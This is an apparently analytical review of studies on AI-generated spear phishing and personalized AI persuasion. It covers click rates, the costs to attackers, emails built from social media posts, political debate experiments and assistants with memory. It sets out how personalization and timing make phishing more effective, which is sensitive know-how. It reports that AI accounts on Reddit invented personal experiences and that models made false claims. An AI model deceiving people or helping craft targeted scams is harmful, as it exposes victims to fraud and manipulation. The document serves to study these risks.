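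| Email | Clicks per 1,000 delivered | Cost of 1,000 emails | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 37 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Generic, by a person | 41 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Personalized automatically | 104 | $30 | $0.29 |
| Personalized by hand | 242 | $2,333 | $9.63 |

At 4.5 cents each, automated emails would cost 44 cents a click. Generic emails remain the cheapest per click, so the relevant price for an attacker is that of the additional clicks. Among people with public information about them, automated personalization adds about 45 clicks per 1,000 emails, at 66 cents each. Switching from automated to handwritten emails adds another 138, at almost $17 each.

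In Heiding and colleagues' middle scenario, the average click is worth about $3.20, so automated personalization pays for itself several times over and writing emails by hand does not. A fraudster targeting a company's bank account would value a click far more and might well write the emails by hand.

Czybik and colleagues point out that one compromised account is often enough to get into an organization. Personalization therefore matters less to an attacker who can email thousands of people, because even generic emails will get dozens of clicks. It matters more when there are few suitable targets. Suppose only ten employees can approve payments, information about all ten is public, and each decides independently whether to click. At this study's click rates, the chance that at least one clicks is 45% for a generic email, 67% for an automatically personalized one and 94% for a handwritten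 one.

Personal detail may also delay the response to an attack. Czybik and colleagues note that filters could have caught their emails once somebody noticed the reused sender names. That requires somebody to report an email. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the share of "report" answers among people who would not open the link fell from 37% to 28% as the personal detail increased, while the share who would delete the email rose from 14% to 20%.

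### Whether a stronger model would close the gap

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 emails by hand. The researcher had the same information as the models, five web pages per target and a list of invented senders, but got 2.3 times their click rate. The models therefore had enough information to do much better but used it badly, a weakness one would expect a stronger model to overcome.

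Part of the problem may have been mistaken identity. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that some profiles blended people with similar names, but they measured word overlap, not whether the facts were true. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, examined a similar system that also started from an email address. In a test on people with personal websites, 85.5% of the email topics it chose matched the social media profiles it had found, but only 50.5% matched the right person's profiles. A human would have noticed many of these mix-ups and left out the doubtful facts.

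Such errors seem to reduce clicks. Maroni sent personalized emails to 28 students, of whom 8 clicked. None of the five whose name was wrong clicked, though this would happen about one time in six even if names made no difference. The topic had a clearer effect, as 7 of the 14 students for whom it was relevant clicked, compared with 1 of the other 14. Two students wrote back to point out a mistake. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with what Francia's participants wrote. A third of their comments about personal details described something that made an email less convincing.

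If Braunschweig emails with wrong facts got no clicks, and correct ones did as well as the handwritten emails, then 43% of the automated emails would have to be correct to produce their click rate. Nobody knows the real share. But the newer agents described above make far fewer mistakes about people, and this alone could close much of the gap in clicks between automated and handwritten emails. Czybik and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers and found its profiles better than those of their local models, but they did not test whether the resulting emails got more clicks.

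The researchers treat the rate for the handwritten emails as an upper bound for stronger models, but the experiment doesn't show that it is one. One expert wrote those emails, spending seven minutes per person, and a good agent could read more than five pages and check its facts. Heiding's automated emails had already matched the human experts' shared email.

There are also reasons to doubt that the gap will close completely. The true rate for the handwritten emails could be as low as 17%, which would make the gap smaller to begin with, and another writer might have done worse. Better writing alone may not help much. The Utrecht thesis *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* describes a phishing simulation at a professional services firm, in which emails by GPT-4o did not do significantly better than those by the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Emails tailored to the organization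 also led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual, possibly because too much personal detail made people suspicious. However, both models were given the demographic and job data they used, so the simulation didn't test the research stage, where the Braunschweig models probably had the most room to improve.

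## Emails built from recent social media posts

The emails that Czybik and colleagues sent in Braunschweig drew mostly on staff pages, which change slowly. That is typical of the field. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, reports that current phishing systems rely on static text and cannot take in changing information. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues came closer to situational context by building emails from people's Instagram posts, including the pictures.

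Readers found these emails much less suspicious than real phishing emails. But the readers didn't know the people in the posts, and the researchers never sent the emails. The study shows what a model can write from a few posts, but gives only indirect evidence on whether using the posts would lead to more clicks. The survey by Francia and colleagues fills part of this gap because its participants judged emails about their own jobs.

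### Five kinds of context and how long they last

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on phishing and similar deceptions and sorted the personal information that attackers use into five dimensions. The table's last column is a rough estimate that does not come from their paper.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example from the study | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the person lives or has been | A storm warning for West Texas | Days for a trip, years for a home town |
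| Relationships | Friends, colleagues, groups | An invitation hinting at a friend of a friend | Months or years |
| Interests | Hobbies, tastes, routines | A link for dog lovers | Often years |
| Sentiment | Moods and attitudes | Congratulations on a new baby | Hours to months |
| Events | Birthdays, holidays, career changes | A birthday greeting | Days or weeks |

The dimensions overlap. A new baby, for example, is both an event and a source of joy. Nearly all of the 23 papers covered relationships, but only about half covered events.

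An email about an event works by matching something the person already has in mind. In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) studied people's reactions to a deceptive email at work and found that insecure behaviour was associated with time pressure and with requests that matched expectations. These expectations can change within days, as they would for Ines, the accounts clerk, after her conference.

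The sender therefore needs to know when the event takes place, and the date of a post is only a rough guide. Ines posted her photo from the airport, but many people post travel pictures after they get home. A system that treated the post date as the trip date would write to them too late.

The study did not test timing. Its posts were up to a year old, and the judges checked whether the details in an email appeared in the posts, not whether they were still current, so an email sent eleven months after the recipient's birthday could pass as a birthday greeting.

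### What twenty posts contain

In July 2024, the researchers obtained a list of 10,000 public Instagram accounts and chose 200 at random. They collected up to 20 of the latest posts from each, going back to June 2023, for a total of 3,268. GPT-4o described the pictures.

To find out how many posts an attacker needs, they added each person's posts one at a time and measured what each one contributed. One measure was normalized entropy:

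H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), divided by log₂ n

Here p(x) is the share of the person's words so far that are x, and n is the number of different words. The result, which lies between 0 and 1, rose steeply over the first three posts and flattened after the fifth. By the tenth, each further post added less than 0.01. The researchers also counted the people, organizations, places and dates that the posts named. Overall, they found that new information levels off after 10 to 15 posts.

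Entropy is a poor guide to what a fraudster could use, because it measures how evenly someone uses different words. In the paper's example, a person posts "I love coffee" and then "Coffee is great". The second post adds two new words, but by the formula, normalized entropy falls from 1 to 0.97 because "coffee" now appears twice.

Counting names is more relevant, but it treats all posts alike. Another post from last spring may add nothing to the previous fifteen, but if Ines posts from an airport tomorrow, that post could be more useful to a fraudster than all of those. The levelling off shows that an attacker gains little by reading further back, but it doesn't measure the value of watching for new posts. Most of the names were also of people and organizations, while places and dates, which matter more for timing, accumulated more slowly.

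### 17,916 emails against 3,937 real ones

Five models wrote the emails: the open models Llama 3.3 and Gemma 7B, and the commercial models Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4 from OpenAI and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic. The researchers combined the five dimensions with seven kinds of deception, such as tempting offers, scares and romantic approaches. This gave 35 combinations per profile, or 35,000 emails if each model had written one for every combination. The models produced about half that, 17,916, partly because they could decline when the posts contained too little information. Gemma wrote 5,045 and Gemini only 1,423. Each email cost less than one cent to write.

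Three language models then judged each email on eight yes-or-no criteria, and no model judged an email it had written. On a sample of 150 emails, their majority verdicts matched those of two human annotators 98% of the time. For comparison, the models also judged 3,937 phishing emails from eCrimeX, a database of reported attacks. The eighth criterion, whether an email fits the target's posts, could not apply to the eCrimeX emails, so it is not in the table.

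| Criterion | AI emails, lowest to highest model | Real phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Contains several personal details | 75% to 92% | 9% |
| Gives details about the sender | 57% to 88% | 15% |
| Persuasive | 78% to 100% | 33% |
| Natural language | 100% | 51% |
| Plays on emotions | 74% to 99% | 54% |
| Clear instructions | 79% to 94% | 64% |
| Links and formatting | 98% to 100% | 78% |

The real emails were a weak baseline. Language models had picked them out of a sample of 6,000 as spear phishing, which the paper defines as targeted and personalized, but only 9% contained several personal details, so most were closer to generic phishing. People had also reported all of them, so the most convincing real attacks may be missing.

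Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues argue that the advantage of the AI emails comes mainly from the social media context, because the gaps are largest for personal and sender details and smaller for writing quality. The table only partly supports this, since the gap in natural language is 49 points, larger than the gap in sender details for Gemma (44) or Llama (42). Separating the effect of context from that of fluency would require emails written by the same models without the posts.

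The "personal details" the judges found may also not always have been true. GPT-4 wrote another batch of emails for which the paper gives no score for fit with the posts, presumably because there were no posts to check them against. The judges still found personal details in 93% of these emails, more than in any batch built from profiles, so a model can apparently make an email look personal without knowing anything about the recipient.

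### Seventy readers who were not the targets

For the user study, the researchers recruited 70 American adults online and randomly divided them into two groups of 35. One group read AI-generated emails and the other read real phishing emails. Each person saw three of these emails, mixed with two genuine office emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, and rated each email's suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5.

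| Group | Phishing emails | Genuine emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Real phishing emails | 4.44 | 2.83 | 1.61 |

The gap between 2.75 and 4.44 is very unlikely to be due to chance. On average, readers also found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than genuine office mail. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because an Enron email makes little sense to someone who never worked there, and readers rated the genuine emails near the middle of the scale. The researchers also selected the 35 AI emails as representative examples, so they could have chosen better ones than usual.

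The readers saw screenshots without names or working links, and judged whether each email looked as if it had been written for a specific person. They could not tell whether the personal details were true. The person whose posts were used might have reacted differently, either because the email mentioned a trip they were really on or because it got the trip wrong. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that sending such emails to their targets would have raised serious ethical problems. The readers' ratings measure how plausible an email looks to an outsider, not how often targets would click.

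Among the AI emails, those that seemed more personal also seemed less suspicious (a rank correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The same readers gave both ratings, so a good overall impression could have influenced both. The ten most suspicious emails were mostly romantic approaches, scares and offers of an exchange. The least suspicious included follow-ups to something the person had posted about doing, such as a recruiter's message after a post about looking for work. These follow-ups depend most on situational context, but each kind of deception received only 15 ratings.

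The posts and most of the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably write better emails and make fewer mistakes about people, but researchers would still have to measure how the targets respond.

### How many true facts an email needs

A typical email in the study contained only one or two true details about the person, and the model invented the rest. In one example, the person had posted match highlights from a football club. The email mentioned that club, but the model invented the sender, who claimed to run the club's fan group, and the fan meeting he announced.

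One true cue can be enough because the invented details concern the sender's life, which the reader can't easily check. But readers know at once whether a statement about their own life is true, so each added fact about them brings a risk. Chen and colleagues' agent, described earlier, got 93% of its facts right. If errors are independent, an email with two such facts has an 86% chance of being free of errors, and an email with five has a 70% chance.

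In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 17 of the 25 participants said that relevant details had made some text messages more convincing, and 17 said that wrong, irrelevant or vague details had made other messages seem suspicious. Accurate details can also raise suspicion. One participant distrusted a message about their studio equipment because they had never mentioned the equipment online.

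Older experiments also suggest that a few facts can make an email much more convincing. In *Less is More* (2020), the detection rate fell from 94% to 38% when emails contained information about both the sender and the recipient. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, attackers who knew more about their targets tried a wider range of stories and succeeded more often. With a pretext about a bank account, for instance, some posed as a friend or colleague instead of a company, and such impersonations worked much better. Their success did not come from putting more facts into each email. Emails that drew on a target's family or career did no better than those that used only basics such as name and location, though some of these groups had as few as six emails, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The targets were students playing fictional employees, but the result makes sense,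 because an attacker who has read twenty posts can choose the most useful fact and leave out the rest.

Maroni also built emails from social media profiles and sent them to 28 students. These emails got 8 clicks, compared with 1 from 28 students who received a generic email. The two groups are hard to compare, however. Maroni explains that the students who got personalized emails had volunteered through a form that professors shared in security and machine learning courses, while the university's IT department supplied the others from its phishing-awareness programme. In an earlier check on other people's Instagram accounts, the system had collected fewer than five posts per profile on average, so it did not need a long history to find a topic. It favoured recent activity when choosing a topic, but the analysis did not compare new posts with old ones.

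### Emails about the reader's own job

The survey by Francia and colleagues tests the effect of adding facts more cleanly, because the same people judged emails with different amounts of detail. Each participant read eight GPT-4o emails in random order, two at each of four levels of detail. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

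| What GPT-4o knew | Convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The first three levels contain trait data, and the fourth adds a current project, which is situational context. Adding the project raised the share of people who would open the link by nearly 7 percentage points, while adding the person's duties had not changed that share. Based on the published estimates, adding the project raised convincingness by about 3.5 points (95% interval roughly 0 to 7) and multiplied the odds of opening the link by about 1.65 (1.1 to 2.5).

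This is one of the few results that come close to isolating situational context, since the model and the readers stayed the same. But the emails that added the project also added the coworker's name, which changed who they seemed to come from. In 300 of the 358 emails at the fourth level, a named person mentioned the coworker, and 47.3% of these drew a stated click. The other 58 came from a department or from a named person who didn't mention the coworker. The published counts imply that only 12 of these (21%) drew a stated click, a lower rate than for emails that used the employer alone.

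GPT-4o had the same facts for both sets, so if the difference is real, how an email uses a fact can matter more than access to the fact. But GPT-4o also chose the senders, and the emails may have differed in other ways.

The model could also invent the pretext, and a good pretext could make up for missing detail. The paper includes altered versions of four emails that one production manager saw. The manager gave 100 points to a notice about the employee benefits portal, which mentioned only the employer, and 70 to a message about a current project that named a coworker. A benefits notice is relevant to nearly every employee, so it has the premise alignment described earlier without any personal research.

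It is harder to tell whether an email's fit with the reader changed the outcome, because every email used the reader's own details. A direct test would have given some participants emails built from another person's job. The evidence on fit comes from participants' written explanations. Personal details or relevance to their work came up in 61% of explanations of what made an email convincing, compared with 31% of explanations of what made one unconvincing. One participant was taken in by a message about scheduling because scheduling was "one of the most integral parts of my job". Another rejected a message because their workplace had no events coordination team.

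Some of the mismatches concerned the channel or the requested action rather than facts about the person. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because the real request would have come by phone or through a chat program such as Microsoft Teams. Of 161 comments on the requested action, 123 were negative. For example, some participants knew that their employer never asks staff to update accounts by email. An outsider would have trouble learning such habits from Instagram posts, but a system with access to someone's work messages could see them directly.

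## Debates and political conversations in which the AI knew about the person

Outside phishing, the debate about personalized AI persuasion centers on two experiments on political opinions. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters when it had a few basic facts about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues tested about 85 times as many participants and found that personal information made the AI more persuasive by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

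The two results conflict less than they seem to. The best-known figure from the debates, a rise of about 81% in odds, compares an AI that had personal data with humans who had none. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data could be due to chance. Neither team set out to give the AI situational context, such as what the person was doing that week.

### Six facts about a debating opponent

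Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans online between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then paired each participant with either another participant or GPT-4 and assigned the pair one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They also assigned sides at random, so many people argued for something they did not believe.

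In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's six answers. GPT-4 was instructed to use them to make its arguments more convincing. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and took about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no data about the participant.

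| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human without data | reference | |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% rise in the odds of agreement means a smaller percentage rise in the number of people who agree. If 30% of people would end up agreeing with a human opponent, the odds are 0.43. Raising them by 81% gives 0.78, or 44% of people. Salvi and colleagues also express the result as personalized GPT-4 being more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of comparisons, excluding ties.

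The last row of the table differs from the reference in two ways, because the opponent is an AI and also has the data. The effect of the data alone is the difference between the bottom two rows. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. The team's *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, gives a 48.7% increase in odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The best estimate is still a substantial advantage for the personalized version, but only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to rule out that the data made no difference.

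Human debaters gained no measurable advantage from the same data. Salvi and colleagues point out that they had to read the profile and work out how to use it under time pressure, which is not an obstacle for a language model.

The results are also hard to apply to ordinary conversations because the debate format assigned participants a side to defend. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards their assigned side. Someone who spends ten minutes defending school uniforms may come to favor them. On the five-point scale, personalized GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further than a human without data did (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60), but part of that difference comes from participants moving away from the human opponents.

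It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the six facts. Its writing style was almost the same with and without them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different arguments, for example by mentioning the cost of school clothes to someone who is out of work, but they did not test this systematically.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) misreads the 81% as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data". The paper converts the 81% to an effect of 0.33 standard deviations and uses that to decide how many participants its own experiment needed. The same conversion turns the corrected figure for personalization alone into about 0.22, an effect that takes more than twice as many participants to detect.

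In their experiment, 835 participants read short texts on ten political issues. GPT-4 wrote its texts from a similar profile plus a personal value that the reader had described, but these changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. This is only a weak reason not to expect much from a demographic profile, because the experiment had no GPT-4 texts written without one. It therefore can't show whether the profile helped, did nothing or made the texts worse.

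### Three ways to personalize a political conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political statements, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers personalized conversations in three ways, and randomly determined whether a model had information about the participant.

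| Method | Information used | How the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Starting score from 0 to 100 and a written explanation of it | The researchers added it to the model's instructions |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and importance of the issue | About half of the training conversations included it |
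| Reward model | The same as for fine-tuning | A second model could use it when choosing among possible replies |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on selected examples, here about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. A reward model is a separate model that scores possible replies. This one was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the person's opinion most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

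Averaged over all methods and experiments, personalization increased the attitude shift by 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it shifted attitudes by 8.5 points, so personalization made the AI about 5% more persuasive. The sample was large enough to show that the effect is real but small for these methods. The 11 estimates behind this average range from −0.20 to +0.94 points. Averaged the same way, they come to about 0.7 points where a reward model chose the replies and 0.4 elsewhere, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

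Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask about the person's current circumstances. These could have come up only by chance, for example if someone like Ines, the accounts clerk, explained her doubts about a four-day week by mentioning the invoices piling up on her desk that month.

The models given no personal information could also learn about people as they talked. A participant who objects to a tax because it would hurt her parents' shop tells the model something more useful than her age. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of having personal information before the conversation, which is probably smaller than the benefit of having it at all.

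Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect of personalization as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to political messages. Personalization can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose one argument moves half the population by 9 points and the other half by 8, while a second argument does the reverse. Using the first argument on everyone gives an average of 8.5. Choosing the better argument for each person gives 9, a gain of half a point. If the weaker argument moved people by 2 points instead of 8, the gain would be 3.5.

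The small gain could reasonably mean that people respond similarly to the same arguments, but it could also mean that the models were bad at picking the right argument for each person. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Even if people did respond similarly, the result applies only to political arguments and to the information the researchers collected. People who respond similarly to an argument about rail fares may still respond very differently from one another to a message about a train they are waiting for.

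An effect as small as 0.43 points would raise the odds in the debate experiment by only a few percent. That is within the debate experiment's corrected interval of −2.9% to +127.6%, so the two experiments are statistically compatible. The larger experiment is much better evidence on the average effect of personal data in conversation. The effect could still be larger in the debates' unusual format, where GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage.

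### Supplying facts works better than knowing the listener

The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as they could, and another was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. This information prompt beat the simple one by 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), more than five times the gain from personalization. The next table compares all eight. Its last column shows how many checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density.

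| Instruction | Effect compared with the simple prompt, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Simple prompt | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
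| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The two least successful strategies depend most on the listener. One fits the argument to the person's values, and the other, which campaigners call deep canvassing, spends the first part of the conversation asking about the person's views. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. They also used the fewest facts, so attending to the listener may reduce persuasion only because it leaves less room for evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues add that human canvassers might do better with these methods than an AI, since people may not experience an AI as empathetic.

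Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, all the personal information added as much persuasion as between one and two extra claims. The type of claim evidently matters as well as the number, since models that cited what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as with the simple prompt, but were no more persuasive.

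Persuasive claims can also be false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling one model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. They appear to be a side effect of making so many claims. An information-heavy conversation is therefore not necessarily rational persuasion as defined earlier.

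### AI against debaters and professional canvassers

A second set of experiments supports the idea that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations in which people talked to an AI or a human. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all using the information strategy. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online panel to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

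| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then used about 54% more facts per conversation, but their one-point improvement could be due to chance.

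The AI normally answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI match the debaters' usual length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6). The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This restriction changed both message length and response speed, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Length probably mattered more. The slowed AI's conversations had almost as many turns as the others, so it made fewer claims because its messages were shorter. The delay may still have had an effect, for instance by giving people time to think of objections.

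Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). This is a correlation between group averages, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. But together with the result from the slowed AI, it is good evidence that the number of claims explains most of the AI's lead. Listeners also seemed unable to tell when claims were inaccurate, since a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

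The AI evidently didn't need a profile of the listener to outperform experts, but none of the conditions varied what it knew about the listener, so we can't tell whether a profile would have increased its lead. None of the lead survived the limit on length, whereas one would expect some of it to survive if the AI's main strength were reading the other person. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers note that the AI's advantage might not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts.

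They offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, the number of claims might make a case look strong, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular listener. If the last explanation is right, quantity could partly replace personalization. For example, a model limited to two sentences would have to select an argument for a four-day week that suits Ines, but a model that can give her twenty arguments wouldn't have to identify the right one.

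This might explain why the estimated benefit of personal data was larger in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where GPT-4 had to be brief, but that estimate is so uncertain that this is only a guess. A researcher could test it by limiting an AI to short messages and randomly varying whether it has a profile of the other person.

### From opinions to donations

People's political attitudes only partly predict what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The 2026 experiments therefore included a test with real money, in which participants had a conversation about the charity Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

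Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected money for this charity for seven years. The AI was again instructed to use facts, this time about what a donation achieves, and it raised donations more than the canvassers did without using a personal profile. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision, and the result may not hold for larger sums.

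Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

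A persuader who needs a decision on a particular day, such as an election campaign or a fundraiser, may not mind if the effect fades later. It can hold its conversations shortly before the decision, so it would help to know when a person is about to decide. None of these experiments tested that kind of timing.

### Messages matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used psychological profiles instead of demographic ones. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, they had ChatGPT write messages for particular kinds of people, such as extraverts or people with certain moral values. According to Dalmiere and colleagues' summary, the four studies had 1,788 participants, and the personalized messages were significantly more influential than the others.

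Much of this work measured how effective people found a message, which is easier to change than an opinion. An extravert may well prefer a phone advertisement about parties to one about quiet evenings without becoming any more likely to buy the phone. The researchers also told ChatGPT which trait to write for. A system outside a laboratory would have to infer the trait first, and its mistakes would reduce the benefit.

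By contrast, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to people's personal attributes were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones. Giving GPT-4 more attributes or different ones did not change this. The researchers suggest that the best case for a policy may be the same for most people. Another possible explanation they give is that GPT-4 has an inaccurate picture of what small demographic groups believe, and so tailors its messages to the wrong views.

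Teeny and Matz responded that this result doesn't prove that AI can't personalize effectively. Hackenburg and Margetts agree in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one prompting method, and they expected that later models or other methods might do better. The later experiments with 76,977 people partly support them, since they found a very small advantage from personalization.

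The subject of the message may also explain part of the disagreement. Tastes in phones and holidays differ widely, so matching an advertisement to a person can help more than matching an argument about taxes. The type of profile matters too, because someone's age and party allow only a rough guess about what will appeal to them, whereas a measured personality trait may be more directly related to it. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of profile using the same messages and the same measure of attitude change.

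Both kinds of profile consist of trait data, so these experiments provide little evidence about what a persuader could do with knowledge of someone's current situation, such as a flight that has just been cancelled.

### The unauthorized experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalized AI arguments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments before the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Neither the users nor the moderators had consented, and the forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments.

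The researchers used three versions of the system. The generic version received only the user's post. The personalized version also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. The researchers had fine-tuned the third version on comments that had earned deltas.

Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that about 18% of the personalized comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those from the fine-tuned version and 3% of comments by human users. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish the study. The draft describes the methods only briefly, so outsiders can't check most of the analysis.

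The figures for humans and AI are hard to compare. The human rate came from ordinary forum comments, many of which may have been brief or careless, whereas the AI wrote a considered argument every time. Some of the AI accounts also invented personal experiences, including being a rape survivor and working as a trauma counsellor. Comments that relied on these stories were deceptive, and the draft does not show how many deltas the system would have earned without them.

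The comparison between the personalized and generic versions is more informative, because both were AI systems used on the same forum. The difference was about one percentage point, too small to show that the profiles helped. This is consistent with the much larger British experiments, although a delta and a shift on a 100-point scale measure different things. The generic version also had a good deal of information about its target, since users of the forum explain their opinion and reasons when they post.

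The posting histories could also have supplied situational context. For example, someone arguing about rent control might have written about an eviction notice the week before. But the system reduced each history to five attributes. Four were stable, and the fifth, location, was only where the person seemed to live. The system's arguments therefore could not draw on recent events in the user's life unless the post itself mentioned them.

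## Assistants that know their user

The system used on Reddit had to guess facts about strangers from their old posts. An ordinary assistant gets much better information directly from its user. Ines, the accounts clerk, might ask a chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord on Monday and an expenses claim on Tuesday. She might also have connected it to her email.

Experiments from 2026 had mixed results on whether knowing about the user makes an assistant more influential. Personal information weakened one assistant's arguments, strengthened another's, and had no clear effect on a third that was trying to manipulate people. Most of this information described people's traits, and none of it came from their mail or calendars.

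### Where the information comes from

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources that ChatGPT can use, which depend on the user's plan and region. The examples about Ines are invented.

| Source | How the information gets there | What it might reveal about Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | She writes them | She works in accounts and likes short answers |
| Saved memories | She asks for one, or ChatGPT saves it unasked | She is nervous about public speaking |
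| Past chats | She mentions things while asking for help | She has fallen out with her landlord |
| Files | She keeps them in her ChatGPT library | She is giving a talk at the conference |
| Connected apps | She links an account such as Gmail | Her flight has moved to the evening |

Custom instructions change only when the user edits them, so they mostly hold trait data. Past chats can include last night's quarrel, but only if the user mentioned it. Other people keep adding to connected apps, so these can hold news the user hasn't mentioned. If the airline emails Ines a new flight time and the assistant checks her mail while helping her, it has live context even if she never tells it about the change.

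Google began offering something similar, called Personal Intelligence, in January 2026. According to Google, its Gemini assistant can use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube history, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. Users choose which apps to connect, as Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* explains. Fortune (2026) gives the examples of finding a licence plate number in the user's photos and planning a family holiday from past trips.

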